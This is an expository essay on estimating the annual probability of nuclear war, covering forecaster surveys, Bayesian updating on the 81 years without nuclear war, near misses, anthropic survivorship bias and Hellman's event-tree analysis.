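People often cite both forecasts as examples of failed alarm, but they failed to very different degrees. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecast over another. It is the probability that one forecast gave to the outcome, divided by the probability that the other gave to it. Multiplying the earlier odds between the forecasts by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose Snow's near-certainty meant a 95% chance of a nuclear explosion in war within the decade, and a rival said 10%. Snow then gave a 5% chance to a decade without one, and the rival gave 90%. The ratio is 18 in the rival's favour, so someone who had thought the two equally credible should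 now favour the rival by 18 to 1.

Suppose a rival to the Lugar forecast of 20% a decade had put the chance of an attack at 5%. A decade without an attack is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, times as likely under the rival's forecast, so someone who began with even odds should end up only 54% confident in the rival. Even if the rival had ruled out an attack, the ratio would be just 1.25. Starting from even odds, it would take 18 decades without an attack to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the 5% forecast. The quiet decade after 2005 is therefore very weak evidence against the specialists Lugar's office asked.

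Tetlock's 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat against a military or civilian target. Their average answers appear below, with the constant annual probability each implies and the figures implied by Gross's rate.

| Period | Proliferation specialists | Generalists | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% (0.5% a year) | 13% (1.4% a year) | 18% |
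| 25 years | 11% (0.5% a year) | 18% (0.8% a year) | 40% |
| 50 years | 29% (0.7% a year) | 30% (0.7% a year) | 64% |
| 100 years | 40% (0.5% a year) | 42% (0.5% a year) | 87% |

Because the question covered even a single weapon, the answers should be higher than for a nuclear war that kills millions. But they are well below Gross's, and his 2% is about four times the rate the specialists' answers imply for a century. Gross could fairly reply that 1997 was a good year for arms control and that he is judging a worse world. The specialists also disagreed widely, and their answers for the century had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. The forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, so the specialists' average of 5% for the first decade could come from half of them answering 0 and the rest 10%.

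The generalists' answers imply an annual risk of 1.4% over the next decade but 0.5% over the next century. They may have expected the danger to fade, but people are also known to underestimate how fast a risk accumulates. On the other questions, most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. Gross avoids this mistake by compounding an annual rate.

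The specialists scored better on nuclear war over the 25 years because they gave it a lower chance and it didn't happen. On average they gave a 0.89 probability to no war, and the generalists gave 0.82. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.09, which would raise the probability that the specialists' estimate is the better one from 50% to only 52%. If a war had broken out, the generalists would have scored better. Tetlock and colleagues warn that one ill-timed war could discredit the best forecasters wherever informed opinion takes a danger less seriously than the public does.

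Forecasters who considered deterrence fragile gave much higher chances of nuclear war, with a correlation of 0.55 for the ten-year question and 0.77 for the century. Studying proliferation hadn't moved people toward either side of that argument, since the specialists averaged 4.8 and the generalists 4.7 on a nine-point scale from fragile to robust. Gross thinks that deterrence has no stable outcome among nine powers, so one would expect a high estimate from him whatever the news in a given year.

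### How a single number spreads

The *Stern Review*, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, saw no ethical reason to count people for less because they are born later. It did allow for the possibility that humanity would die out, and assumed a 0.1% chance of this each year. It used that figure as a discount rate on future harm, which was small enough to give future generations nearly full weight.

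Later writers cited the 0.1% annual figure as an estimate of the risk of human extinction. Around 0.8% of the world's people die each year from all ordinary causes, so on that reading extinction would account for about one expected death in nine. That is an odd result. It could conceivably be true, but it would need an argument, which a modelling assumption doesn't provide. Beard and colleagues include the figure among their 67 claims as an example of an opinion offered without clear reasoning, and note that its purpose was to set a discount rate.

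An informal 2008 survey of researchers circulated in a similar way. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, the author bets that most of his readers had at some point seen the survey's figures for extinction by 2100, and he thinks those figures influenced his own choice of career. According to Beard and colleagues' appendix, the survey had only 13 participants.

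Estimates like these spread because there are few of them and the subject is important. People who have to produce an estimate look up the existing ones and stay close to them, so the next person finds one more figure in the same range. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who puts the risk from some new hazard at 5%. Others defer to that figure, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that would have become the moderate position instead.

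Agreement between published estimates can therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears. If Gross and two other people all begin from Perry's 1%, their three figures mostly reflect Perry's judgement. The post's remedy is to collect as many estimates as possible, so that readers have several anchors that bias them in different directions, and to offer a blank form that people can fill in before they see anyone else's answers.

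### The case against giving a number

Some critics think nobody should offer probabilities for such events. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in 2024 about extinction caused by AI. They hold that a probability needs support from past cases, a theory or the forecaster's proven skill, and that estimates of AI extinction risk have none of these. The premises apply to nuclear war to different extents.

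*There is no reference class.* A reference class is a set of similar past cases from which to take a frequency, as an insurer does with house fires. Humanity has never gone extinct, so this premise is plainly right for extinction. Records of smaller disasters aren't a reliable substitute. titotal takes a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which attacks become steadily rarer as the death toll rises, and extends the trend to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction within 50 years. He advises against taking that figure seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude, and the calculation assumes that it continues for another seven. A slight downward curve would make the result a thousand times smaller. There is more evidence about nuclear war, since nuclear powers have confronted each other for decades,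 but the cases are few and no two are much alike.

*There is no adequate theory.* Astronomers can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth because they know the laws that govern its motion. Theories of deterrence don't yield a rate of war, and Tetlock's forecasters couldn't agree on whether deterrence is fragile. People often reason in stages instead. This can go badly wrong, as titotal shows with the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the contest and multiplied the chances together. He probably went wrong by treating the stages as more independent than they were, since a candidate who gets through one is more likely to get through the next.

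*No forecaster has shown skill at predicting nuclear war.* Tetlock's specialists showed some skill on proliferation, but ordinary scoring could hardly reveal such skill on nuclear war. In a year without a war, a forecast of 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and a forecast of 0.2% gets 0.000004, a difference too small to notice among a forecaster's other scores. Even in a year with a war, the scores would be close, at 0.960 and 0.996. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In a year with a war, it would be 3.9 for the first forecast and 6.2 for the second, a much heavier penalty. This gives forecasters a better incentive not to dismiss the danger, but they would have to wait just as long for an outcome.

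titotal adds that extinction estimates have nothing to keep them within bounds. Someone who guesses the population of Tanzania knows that it is above 10,000 and below a few billion. The chance of extinction could be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 billion, and people who want to sound modest tend to pick a number that is much too high. His example is a man who knows nothing about volcanoes. Asked about a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, he says 5%, because 1% would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so he is too high by a factor of 700. titotal concludes that estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

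These objections are much stronger against Gross's "half-life of humanity" than against his 2% for nuclear war. A personal estimate of the risk of extinction could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. An estimate of the risk of nuclear war could be wrong by a factor of ten, which is still a serious error. At a tenth of Gross's rate, the median wait for a nuclear war is 346 years.

Beard and colleagues accept much of the criticism but not the conclusion. Of the 66 sources they reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments, and this was true of every source on AI. They rated each method informally for its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its accessibility to small research groups and its usefulness for policy. Six of their ten ratings are:

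| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which map how failures combine | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
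| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

One person's opinion takes almost no effort to produce, which probably explains why it is so common. Replacing it with a simple model doesn't guarantee an improvement. Beard and colleagues mention two papers that applied the same model to the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza and arrived at probabilities more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Their main complaint is that assessors mostly don't state their reasoning and their uncertainty, though doing so would take little extra effort.

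### The case for giving one

A decision about a risk relies on an estimate of it, even if nobody states a number. A government that rejects a measure to halve the risk of nuclear war because it costs too much has in effect judged the risk to be below some level. Others can challenge that level only if it is stated. Because Gross gave figures of 1% and 2%, his critics can argue about whether the risk doubled, and from what, which they couldn't do if he had said only that nuclear war was far too likely.

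A sceptic can answer that many decisions don't need a probability. For example, a hotline between two capitals is cheap enough to be worth having under any annual rate that anyone takes seriously. This is a good answer for cheap measures, but it still relies on someone having in mind a range of rates over which the decision stays the same. So the need to make decisions is a better argument for giving a range than for giving a single figure like 2%.

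Probabilities expressed only in words can be misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are rounded to broad categories, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that American intelligence sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In the tournament, 1,832 volunteers gave percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into categories that correspond to common verbal expressions, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. With two categories, roughly "we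 judge that it will" and "we judge that it won't", the scores became 31% worse on average. With three, for low, moderate and high confidence, they became 12% worse. With seven equal categories, they became only about 2% worse.

For *superforecasters*, defined here as the top 2% of performers each year, the same changes made the scores 562%, 236% and 40% worse. These percentages are large partly because the superforecasters' original errors were small. The ability to draw fine distinctions was associated with practice, teamwork and an hour's training in probability. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for general accuracy, so a physicist's ease with numbers is no reason to think he can distinguish a 2% probability from a 1% probability.

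It is less clear how far this supports numbers like Gross's. The forecasters looked ahead 76 days on average, and they found out whether they had been right. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters did considerably worse on questions more than 12 months ahead. The tournament's questions were also about fairly ordinary events. Precision had mixed benefits for forecasts between 0 and 14%, the range that contains any believable annual probability of nuclear war. Replacing those forecasts with the midpoint of 7% made the average Brier score 3.4% worse but the median slightly better. On a logarithmic score, both the average and the median improved. Only the superforecasters gained clearly from precision in this range.

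A distinction that hardly matters over 76 days can decide the result over a century. The lowest of the seven categories contains both Gross's 2% a year and a rate of 0.1%, which give century risks of 87% and 9.5%. If we replace both rates with 7%, the century risk becomes 99.9% in each case. Verbal categories this coarse are useless for an annual rate that will be compounded. Gross needed a number to make his claim, but no study has shown that anyone can tell 2% a year from 1%, or even from 0.5%, for an event like nuclear war.

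## What the decades without a nuclear war say about the rate

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. People may be unable to tell a 2% annual risk from a 0.5% one by judgement, but the two rates give different chances of going 81 years without a nuclear war, so the record offers a fairly weak check on Gross's figure.

### The chance of 81 quiet years

If the annual probability is a constant p, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is (1 − p)^81. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of each rate against Gross's 2%, which is the chance at that rate divided by the chance at 2%.

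| Annual probability | Chance of 81 years without a nuclear war | Likelihood ratio against 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 4.7 |
| 0.5% | 67% | 3.4 |
| 1% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2% | 19% | 1 |
| 3% | 8% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.08 |

If the annual rate had been 2% all along, the world would have had about a one-in-five chance of getting this far without a nuclear war. That record favours a rate of 0.5% over 2% by 3.4 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally credible would now be 77% confident in the lower one, leaving a 23% chance that Gross's 2% is right. The record favours even a rate of zero, which would have guaranteed no war, over 2% by only 5 to 1. For it to favour 0.5% over 2% by 20 to 1, the world would have to avoid nuclear war until about 2142.

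High rates fit the record less well. At 3.6% a year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is 5%, so statisticians would call 3.6% the 95% upper bound. (Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same answer.) At any higher rate, a record this quiet would occur less than one time in 20, but that doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3.6%. The record gives no lower bound, because a run without a single event is compatible with any rate down to zero.

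### How to update a rate

Bayes's theorem combines these likelihoods with how credible each rate was to begin with, which gives a probability for each rate. Suppose someone considers only four rates and gives each a 25% chance before looking at the record. She multiplies each starting probability, or *prior*, by the chance of the record if that rate were correct. The four products add up to 55.7%, so she divides each by that total to make them add up to 100%.

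| Annual probability | Prior | Chance of the record | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 19.5% | 4.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 25% | 44.3% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 25% | 66.6% | 16.7% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 92.2% | 23.1% | 41% |

Her average annual probability falls from 0.9% to just under 0.6%. Someone who began 70% confident in a 2% rate, with 10% on each of the other rates, would be 40% confident in it after the same evidence. Their average would be about 1.1%, almost twice hers.

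Applying this procedure to Gross's own 2% would be a mistake. He knew about the 81 years when he chose the number, so it may already partly account for them, and updating again would count them twice.

In practice the rate could be anything, not one of four values. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this by treating every probability between 0 and 100% as equally likely beforehand. If an event has happened in k of n years, his *rule of succession* puts its chance next year at

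(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule estimates the annual probability as (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k is the number of years with a nuclear war out of n. With no wars in 81 years, this is 1/83, or 1.2%. A common alternative, the *Jeffreys prior*, puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and near 100%. It changes the rule to (k + ½) / (n + 1), which gives 0.5/82, or 0.6%. Both methods are respectable ways of expressing ignorance, yet switching to the Jeffreys prior roughly halves the estimate. Neither describes what a sensible person thought in 1945, since both start from an average of 50% a year.

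The *gamma prior* allows for more realistic starting opinions. It describes beliefs about the hazard rate λ with two numbers, a and b, and gives each value of λ a weight proportional to

λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ)

The average of this distribution is a/b. The chance of T quiet years is e^(−λT), and multiplying the weight by it gives λ^(a−1) · e^(−(b+T)λ). This is the same kind of distribution with b + T in place of b, so the updated average, or posterior mean, is

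a / (b + T)

One can think of the prior as imaginary experience of a wars in b years, to which history has added T years and no wars. If it had added k wars, the numerator would be a + k. Three people might all start from an average of 2% a year and hold it with different firmness:

- a = 0.5 and b = 25 gives 0.5/106, or 0.5% a year
- a = 1 and b = 50 gives 1/131, or 0.8%
- a = 4 and b = 200 gives 4/281, or 1.4%

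To keep an estimate near 2% a year after 81 years without a nuclear war, a person needs a prior that carries as much weight as several centuries of observation, and nobody has evidence that strong about nuclear war. But the 81 years deserve less than full weight if the person has good reasons to think the present is unlike the past. Compounding any of these average rates over a century would overstate the long-run risk, because the true rate is uncertain.

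### What the count leaves out

The count of years without a nuclear war could also reasonably start later than August 1945. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Hellman starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955 and says that a slightly different date wouldn't change his argument. Someone who thinks we can learn little about the present from the Cold War might start in 1991.

| Start | Quiet years | Chance at 2% a year | Ratio of 0.5% to 2% | 95% upper bound | Laplace | Jeffreys |
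|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 81 | 19% | 3.4 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1955 | 71 | 24% | 2.9 | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1991 | 35 | 49% | 1.7 | 8.2% | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Leaving out the Cold War more than doubles both estimates, although no nuclear war happened in those years. The estimates rise only because there is less evidence to pull them down from the prior. With a record of 35 years, Laplace's rule gives a higher figure than Gross does, but that does not support his figure.

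Whether the record favours Gross's 2% over 0.5% depends on whether 1945 is counted. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, and so counts the Second World War as the one actual case. That makes one event in 82 calendar years. Laplace's rule then gives 2.4% and the Jeffreys version 1.8%, and the likelihood ratio favours 2% over 0.5% by about 1.2 to 1, whereas it favours 0.5% if 1945 is left out.

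The case for leaving out 1945 is good, though. The United States was the only country with the bomb and was already fighting a total war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) adds that Japan did not know the weapons existed, so the threat of them could not have coerced it into surrender. Hellman points out that nobody has used nuclear weapons in a war in which more than one country had them. The 1945 bombings also don't count as a nuclear war that killed millions. They matter mainly to someone estimating the chance of any nuclear use, including against a country that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

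A bigger difficulty is that the rate has surely not been constant. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably accounted for more than 10% of the risk in the 66 years he considers, though it was only 0.13% of the time. He still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark judges that the annual risk certainly fell after 1990 and may well have risen again since. Bunn lists reasons to think the present is more dangerous than the recent past: the United States and Russia have cut off almost all dialogue, and international orders with several great powers tend to be more prone to war than those with two.

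If the rate varies, the 81 years without a nuclear war limit only its average, so they are nearly useless for testing Gross's claim that the rate used to be 1% and has doubled. If it doubled five years ago, the chance of going all 81 years without a nuclear war is 42%, compared with 44% if it had stayed at 1% throughout. The likelihood ratio is 1.05 in favor of a constant rate, which is too small to justify changing one's mind about the doubling.

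### Near misses

Because there have been no nuclear wars to count, researchers study occasions when one might have started. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which tails means no nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in some years the coin teetered on its edge first. A coin that teeters is probably less heavily weighted towards tails than one that falls flat at once.

Engineers use near misses this way. Before July 2000, tyres on the supersonic airliner Concorde failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on the subsonic fleet, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. Concorde still looked safer than any other airliner because it had never had a fatal crash. That month, a burst tyre and a ruptured tank started a fire that brought down a Concorde. Hellman argues that anyone who had studied the earlier tyre failures might well have grounded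 the fleet.

For nuclear war, the simplest version of this method multiplies the number of near misses per year by the average chance that one escalates. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents from the 73 years to 2018 that may have threatened to become nuclear wars, perhaps the largest such set when they published it in 2018. If the average chance of escalation was 1%, these incidents imply a rate of about 0.8% a year. If it was 0.1%, they imply 0.08%. At 5% the rate would be 4.1%, but the chance of getting through all 60 incidents without a nuclear war would be under 5%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the escalation chance, which someone has to guess. Baum and colleagues decline to guess it, saying that how close each incident came to nuclear war is a matter of subtle historical interpretation on which experts disagree.

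Kennedy and his advisers also disagreed about the risk during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Douglas Dillon, one of the advisers, said they hadn't thought there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put it at 1 in 100. Kennedy himself, according to his speechwriter, put the odds of war between one in three and even. (Hellman gives this as the odds of war, while other writers quote it as the odds of nuclear war, which is a narrower event.) Spread over 81 years, a one-in-three chance in that single crisis amounts to an average risk of 0.5% a year, without counting Berlin, Kargil or Ukraine. Bundy's 1 in 100 amounts to 0.012% a year, about a fortieth as much, although he and Kennedy had the same information.

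They also lacked some important information. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on Soviet submarines without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, a fact that came out only 40 years later. By one account, the captain of one submarine ordered his crew to arm the torpedo and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman considers 25% a reasonable chance that the torpedo would have been used, since one of the two officers wanted to use it. That estimate rests on only two people and a disputed story. Baum and colleagues cite other accounts in which the captain was upset but never close to firing. Bennett points out that governments also have very strong incentives to hide nuclear near misses, whereas industries have cut their accident rates by studying theirs.

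Hellman gets his own estimate from two bounds. He considers 10% a year probably too high because the world had survived 66 years without a nuclear war. This is a cautious judgment, since at 10% the chance of surviving that long is only about 1 in 1,000. He considers 0.1% probably too low. At that rate, the expected time before a nuclear war is about 1,000 years. If crises like Cuba come once every 66 years, about 15 would occur in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. He then settles on 1%, midway between the bounds in orders of magnitude, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%.

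The lower bound depends on the same disputed odds. With Kennedy's one in three, 15 such crises have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one war, but with Bundy's 1 in 100 the chance is 14%, and the argument against 0.1% fails. A war among the 15 is more likely than not only if the chance per crisis is at least 4.5%. Hellman's 1% also depends partly on his choice of upper bound. If he had used the ordinary 95% bound for 66 years, 4.4%, the midpoint would have been 0.7%. That is well within his range, since he claims only an order of magnitude, but his 1% shouldn't count as independent confirmation of Gross's starting figure of 1%.

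### Whether a near miss is bad news

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false and did not pass it on to his superiors, although protocol required him to. Tegmark takes this as a sign of how close the world came to nuclear war, and notes that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed the protocol. One could also take it as a sign that the Soviet system had a person with good judgment where one was needed.

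Chatham House is more pessimistic about such cases in *Too Close for Comfort*, where it expects similar incidents in the future and criticizes lax safety and command and control. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had been careful. Baum and colleagues read him as holding that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war.

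Each side has hold of one factor in the product. Discovering another incident that ended peacefully raises the estimated rate of incidents, which is bad news. It also lowers the estimated chance that an incident escalates, which is good news. If nothing is known about how close the incidents came, the two effects nearly cancel. Laplace's rule puts the escalation chance at 1/(N + 2) after N peaceful incidents, and with N incidents in 81 years the annual rate comes to

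(N / 81) × 1 / (N + 2)

This is 1.0% a year for ten incidents and 1.2% for 60. The length of a list of close calls is therefore poor evidence of either danger or safety.

Details about why an incident stopped can change the estimate. The chance of escalation is low if an independent check worked as designed and would work again, but higher if one officer happened to disobey his instructions, since the next officer may obey. Petrov's case looks more like the second, but it isn't clear that his superiors would have launched if he had reported an attack, and they would have had some minutes to ask the same questions he did. Tertrais could fairly add that people who hold such posts tend to be cautious, so Petrov's doubt was not pure luck.

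Recent cases are no easier to judge. Bunn reports that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The number is similar to Kennedy's, but it depended on a condition that was never met, so the chance for the year must have been lower, though we can't tell from the estimate how much lower. The Carnegie Endowment counts only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. Forecasters would need many near misses and actual uses to calibrate themselves, but they have only one war in which nuclear weapons were used and a few disputed near misses.

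### The histories nobody could observe

A more philosophical objection to drawing comfort from the 81 years is that if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. People who look back will always find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give a simple model of this for natural disasters. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe occurred in some past period and Q the chance that humanity survives one. Among the histories that still contain observers, the proportion with a catastrophe in them is

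PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the proportion is 1 in 11, so catastrophes look 5.5 times rarer than they are. If Q is 100%, the proportion equals P and there is no bias. The bias is larger for deadlier events.

The same formula shows how much the objection could weaken the evidence from the post-1945 record. The table gives the chance, for different values of Q, that observers alive today find no nuclear war in their past, assuming at most one war.

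| Chance that a nuclear war leaves observers | Quiet record at 2% a year | Quiet record at 0.5% a year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | 67% | 3.4 |
| 99% | 20% | 67% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 33% | 80% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 71% | 95% | 1.3 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The decades without a nuclear war are evidence about the rate because most nuclear wars would leave many survivors. If every nuclear war caused extinction, observers would always find a record without one, whatever the rate, and could learn nothing from it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite an estimate that over five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine, and a rival model with less severe results. They think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. On that view Q is close to 100%, and the objection barely lowers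 the ratio of 3.4. Any particular person would probably have died in a war that killed five billion, but even if Q is set to the three-eighths of today's population who would survive it, the ratio is still 2.1.

So survivorship is a reason to distrust the record as evidence about Gross's "half-life of humanity", but hardly a reason to distrust it as evidence about his 2% annual rate. Even for extinction, the objection may be mistaken. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the objection takes humanity's survival as given, when that survival is itself evidence. He compares two studies of the Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns nothing from finding that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence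 for the diet.

To decide which study humanity resembles, Thomas imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. Her existence doesn't depend on the Earth avoiding disaster, so she can treat a long run without a fatal disaster as evidence of a low rate, as one ordinarily would. A human has the same facts, except that he also knows he is the human and not the Martian, and Thomas sees no way for that to bear on the rate of disasters. If Thomas is right, the likelihood ratio is 3.4 in every row of the table.

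Thomas acknowledges that the weak point in his argument is the assumption that people should match their beliefs to known chances starting from when they already know who they are. Someone who starts from total ignorance of who and where they are can reach different answers, and philosophers have not settled this question. Still, Thomas's conclusion is easier to accept than the alternative, which implies that a civilisation could survive a million years with its weapons and learn nothing about whether they were dangerous.

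### Bounds on natural extinction

For natural disasters the record is far longer, and researchers have used it to put firm limits on the risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They assume a constant rate, as for the 81 years, and look for the rate at which the chance of lasting that long falls to one in ten and then to one in a million:

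- one in ten: an annual risk of 1 in 87,000
- one in a million: an annual risk of 1 in 14,000

Natural extinction rates above the first figure are therefore unlikely, and rates above the second are almost ruled out. If the record includes the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, the one-in-ten figure drops to 1 in 870,000. Mammal extinction rates in the fossil record are consistent with these limits.

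They also tested for survivorship bias. A species may need a long time to develop science, in which case any species able to ask the question must have a long past. In their main model, this raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop, because in a very dangerous world the few species that developed science would have done so early and would look back on a short history. The bias becomes severe only if science almost never develops early, which they find implausible. Thomas thinks no correction is necessary.

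In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) bound the rate of events that would sterilise or destroy a planet, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space, without relying on the Earth's survival. If these events were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would rarely have had time to produce any. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using this date and estimates of when habitable planets formed, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given planet less than about once in a billion years.

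Neither bound applies to nuclear war, as both papers state. Early humans survived 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes without facing nuclear weapons, so their survival is not evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Only the years since 1945 count, and there are about 2,500 times fewer of them. Applying Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' one-in-ten test to those years gives an upper limit of 2.8% a year instead of 1 in 87,000.

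Tegmark and Bostrom extend their result to one man-made danger, that a particle accelerator could set off a reaction that destroys the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so if natural catastrophes happen at most once in a billion years, the annual risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion. The same step can't be used to limit the risk of nuclear war, because nothing in nature is equivalent to a missile crisis.

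Modern conditions could also make natural hazards deadlier. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum that the long record ignores how fragile present-day civilisation is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly allow for this. They calculate that modern life would have to make a natural disease between 14 and 870 times more dangerous for it to pose a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction.

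They suspect that man-made risks are much larger than natural ones, and use nuclear war as an example. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, Kennedy's one-in-three odds put the extinction risk in 1962 at 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. But that figure combines the worst year on record with the highest of the estimates. On the same assumption, Gross's 2% gives an extinction risk of 1 in 50,000 a year, which is below the most cautious limit but about 17 times the strictest one.

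## Rates calculated from chains of causes, and the chance that the calculation is wrong

No nuclear war has occurred since 1945, so the record since then puts only loose limits on the annual rate. But there have been crises and false alarms, and an analyst can estimate how often these happen and how likely each further step towards war is. This replaces one guess about the whole path with several about its parts, some of which history can inform.

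An *event tree* starts with a trigger, such as a false alarm, and branches wherever events could go more than one way. Along any branch, the rate of the outcome is the rate of the trigger multiplied by the chance of each step:

rate of war = λ × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Each p is a conditional probability, the chance of that step given that all earlier steps have happened. As a hypothetical example, if serious false alarms occurred twice a year, leaders believed 1% of them, and leaders who believed one launched 10% of the time, the rate of war by this route would be 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2% a year.

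An analyst who draws a *fault tree* begins with the failure and works back through the conditions that could produce it. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and their chances multiply. An OR gate joins routes that could each cause the failure alone, and their rates add. If one route to war has a rate of 0.2% a year and a second has a rate of 0.1%, the total is 0.3%. According to Hellman, such analyses have revealed unforeseen ways that nuclear reactors, space systems and chemical munitions disposal plants could fail.

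### Hellman's chain from Cuba to war

In 2008 Hellman published what he believed to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He was working alone, so he considered only one trigger, a crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012) explains the four steps in plain language in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his Stanford students.

| Step | Input | Basis | Annual rate so far |
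|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 3 times in 50 years | History | 6% |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | History | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgement | 0.2–1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgement | 0.02–0.5% |

The three potential triggers were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis.

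The number of triggers Hellman found, three, doesn't affect the result. If he had found six, the rate of triggers would have doubled, the share that became crises would have halved, and the product would still be one crisis in 50 years. So the two historical steps contain a single piece of data. A count of one in 50 years is compatible with rates from about 0.1% to 9.5% a year (a 90% interval), a much wider range than the 1–4% that Hellman thinks one could argue for.

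For the step from crisis to nuclear use, he relied on the odds that Bundy, Kennedy and others gave for the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He set Bundy's 1% aside because Kennedy's advisers didn't know about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes, and because those who pressed for an invasion of Cuba gave little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops there had short-range nuclear weapons to repel a landing. The troops did have them. This is a good reason to think Bundy was too confident, but it doesn't justify 10% as the minimum. With Bundy's 1%, the final range would be 0.002% to 0.01% a year.

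The last step has even less support. Hellman thinks Kennedy may have meant full-scale war, in which case his odds already include this step and the result should be 0.2% to 1%. Hellman included the 10–50% factor partly to avoid looking alarmist. Beard and colleagues object to this as cherry-picking, and they have a point, since how an estimate will look has no bearing on whether it is right. Hellman has since become more pessimistic. In *CMC at 60* (2022), he put the chance that a crisis like that of 1962 ends in full-scale nuclear war above 10%. At one crisis every 50 years, that means more than 0.2% a year.

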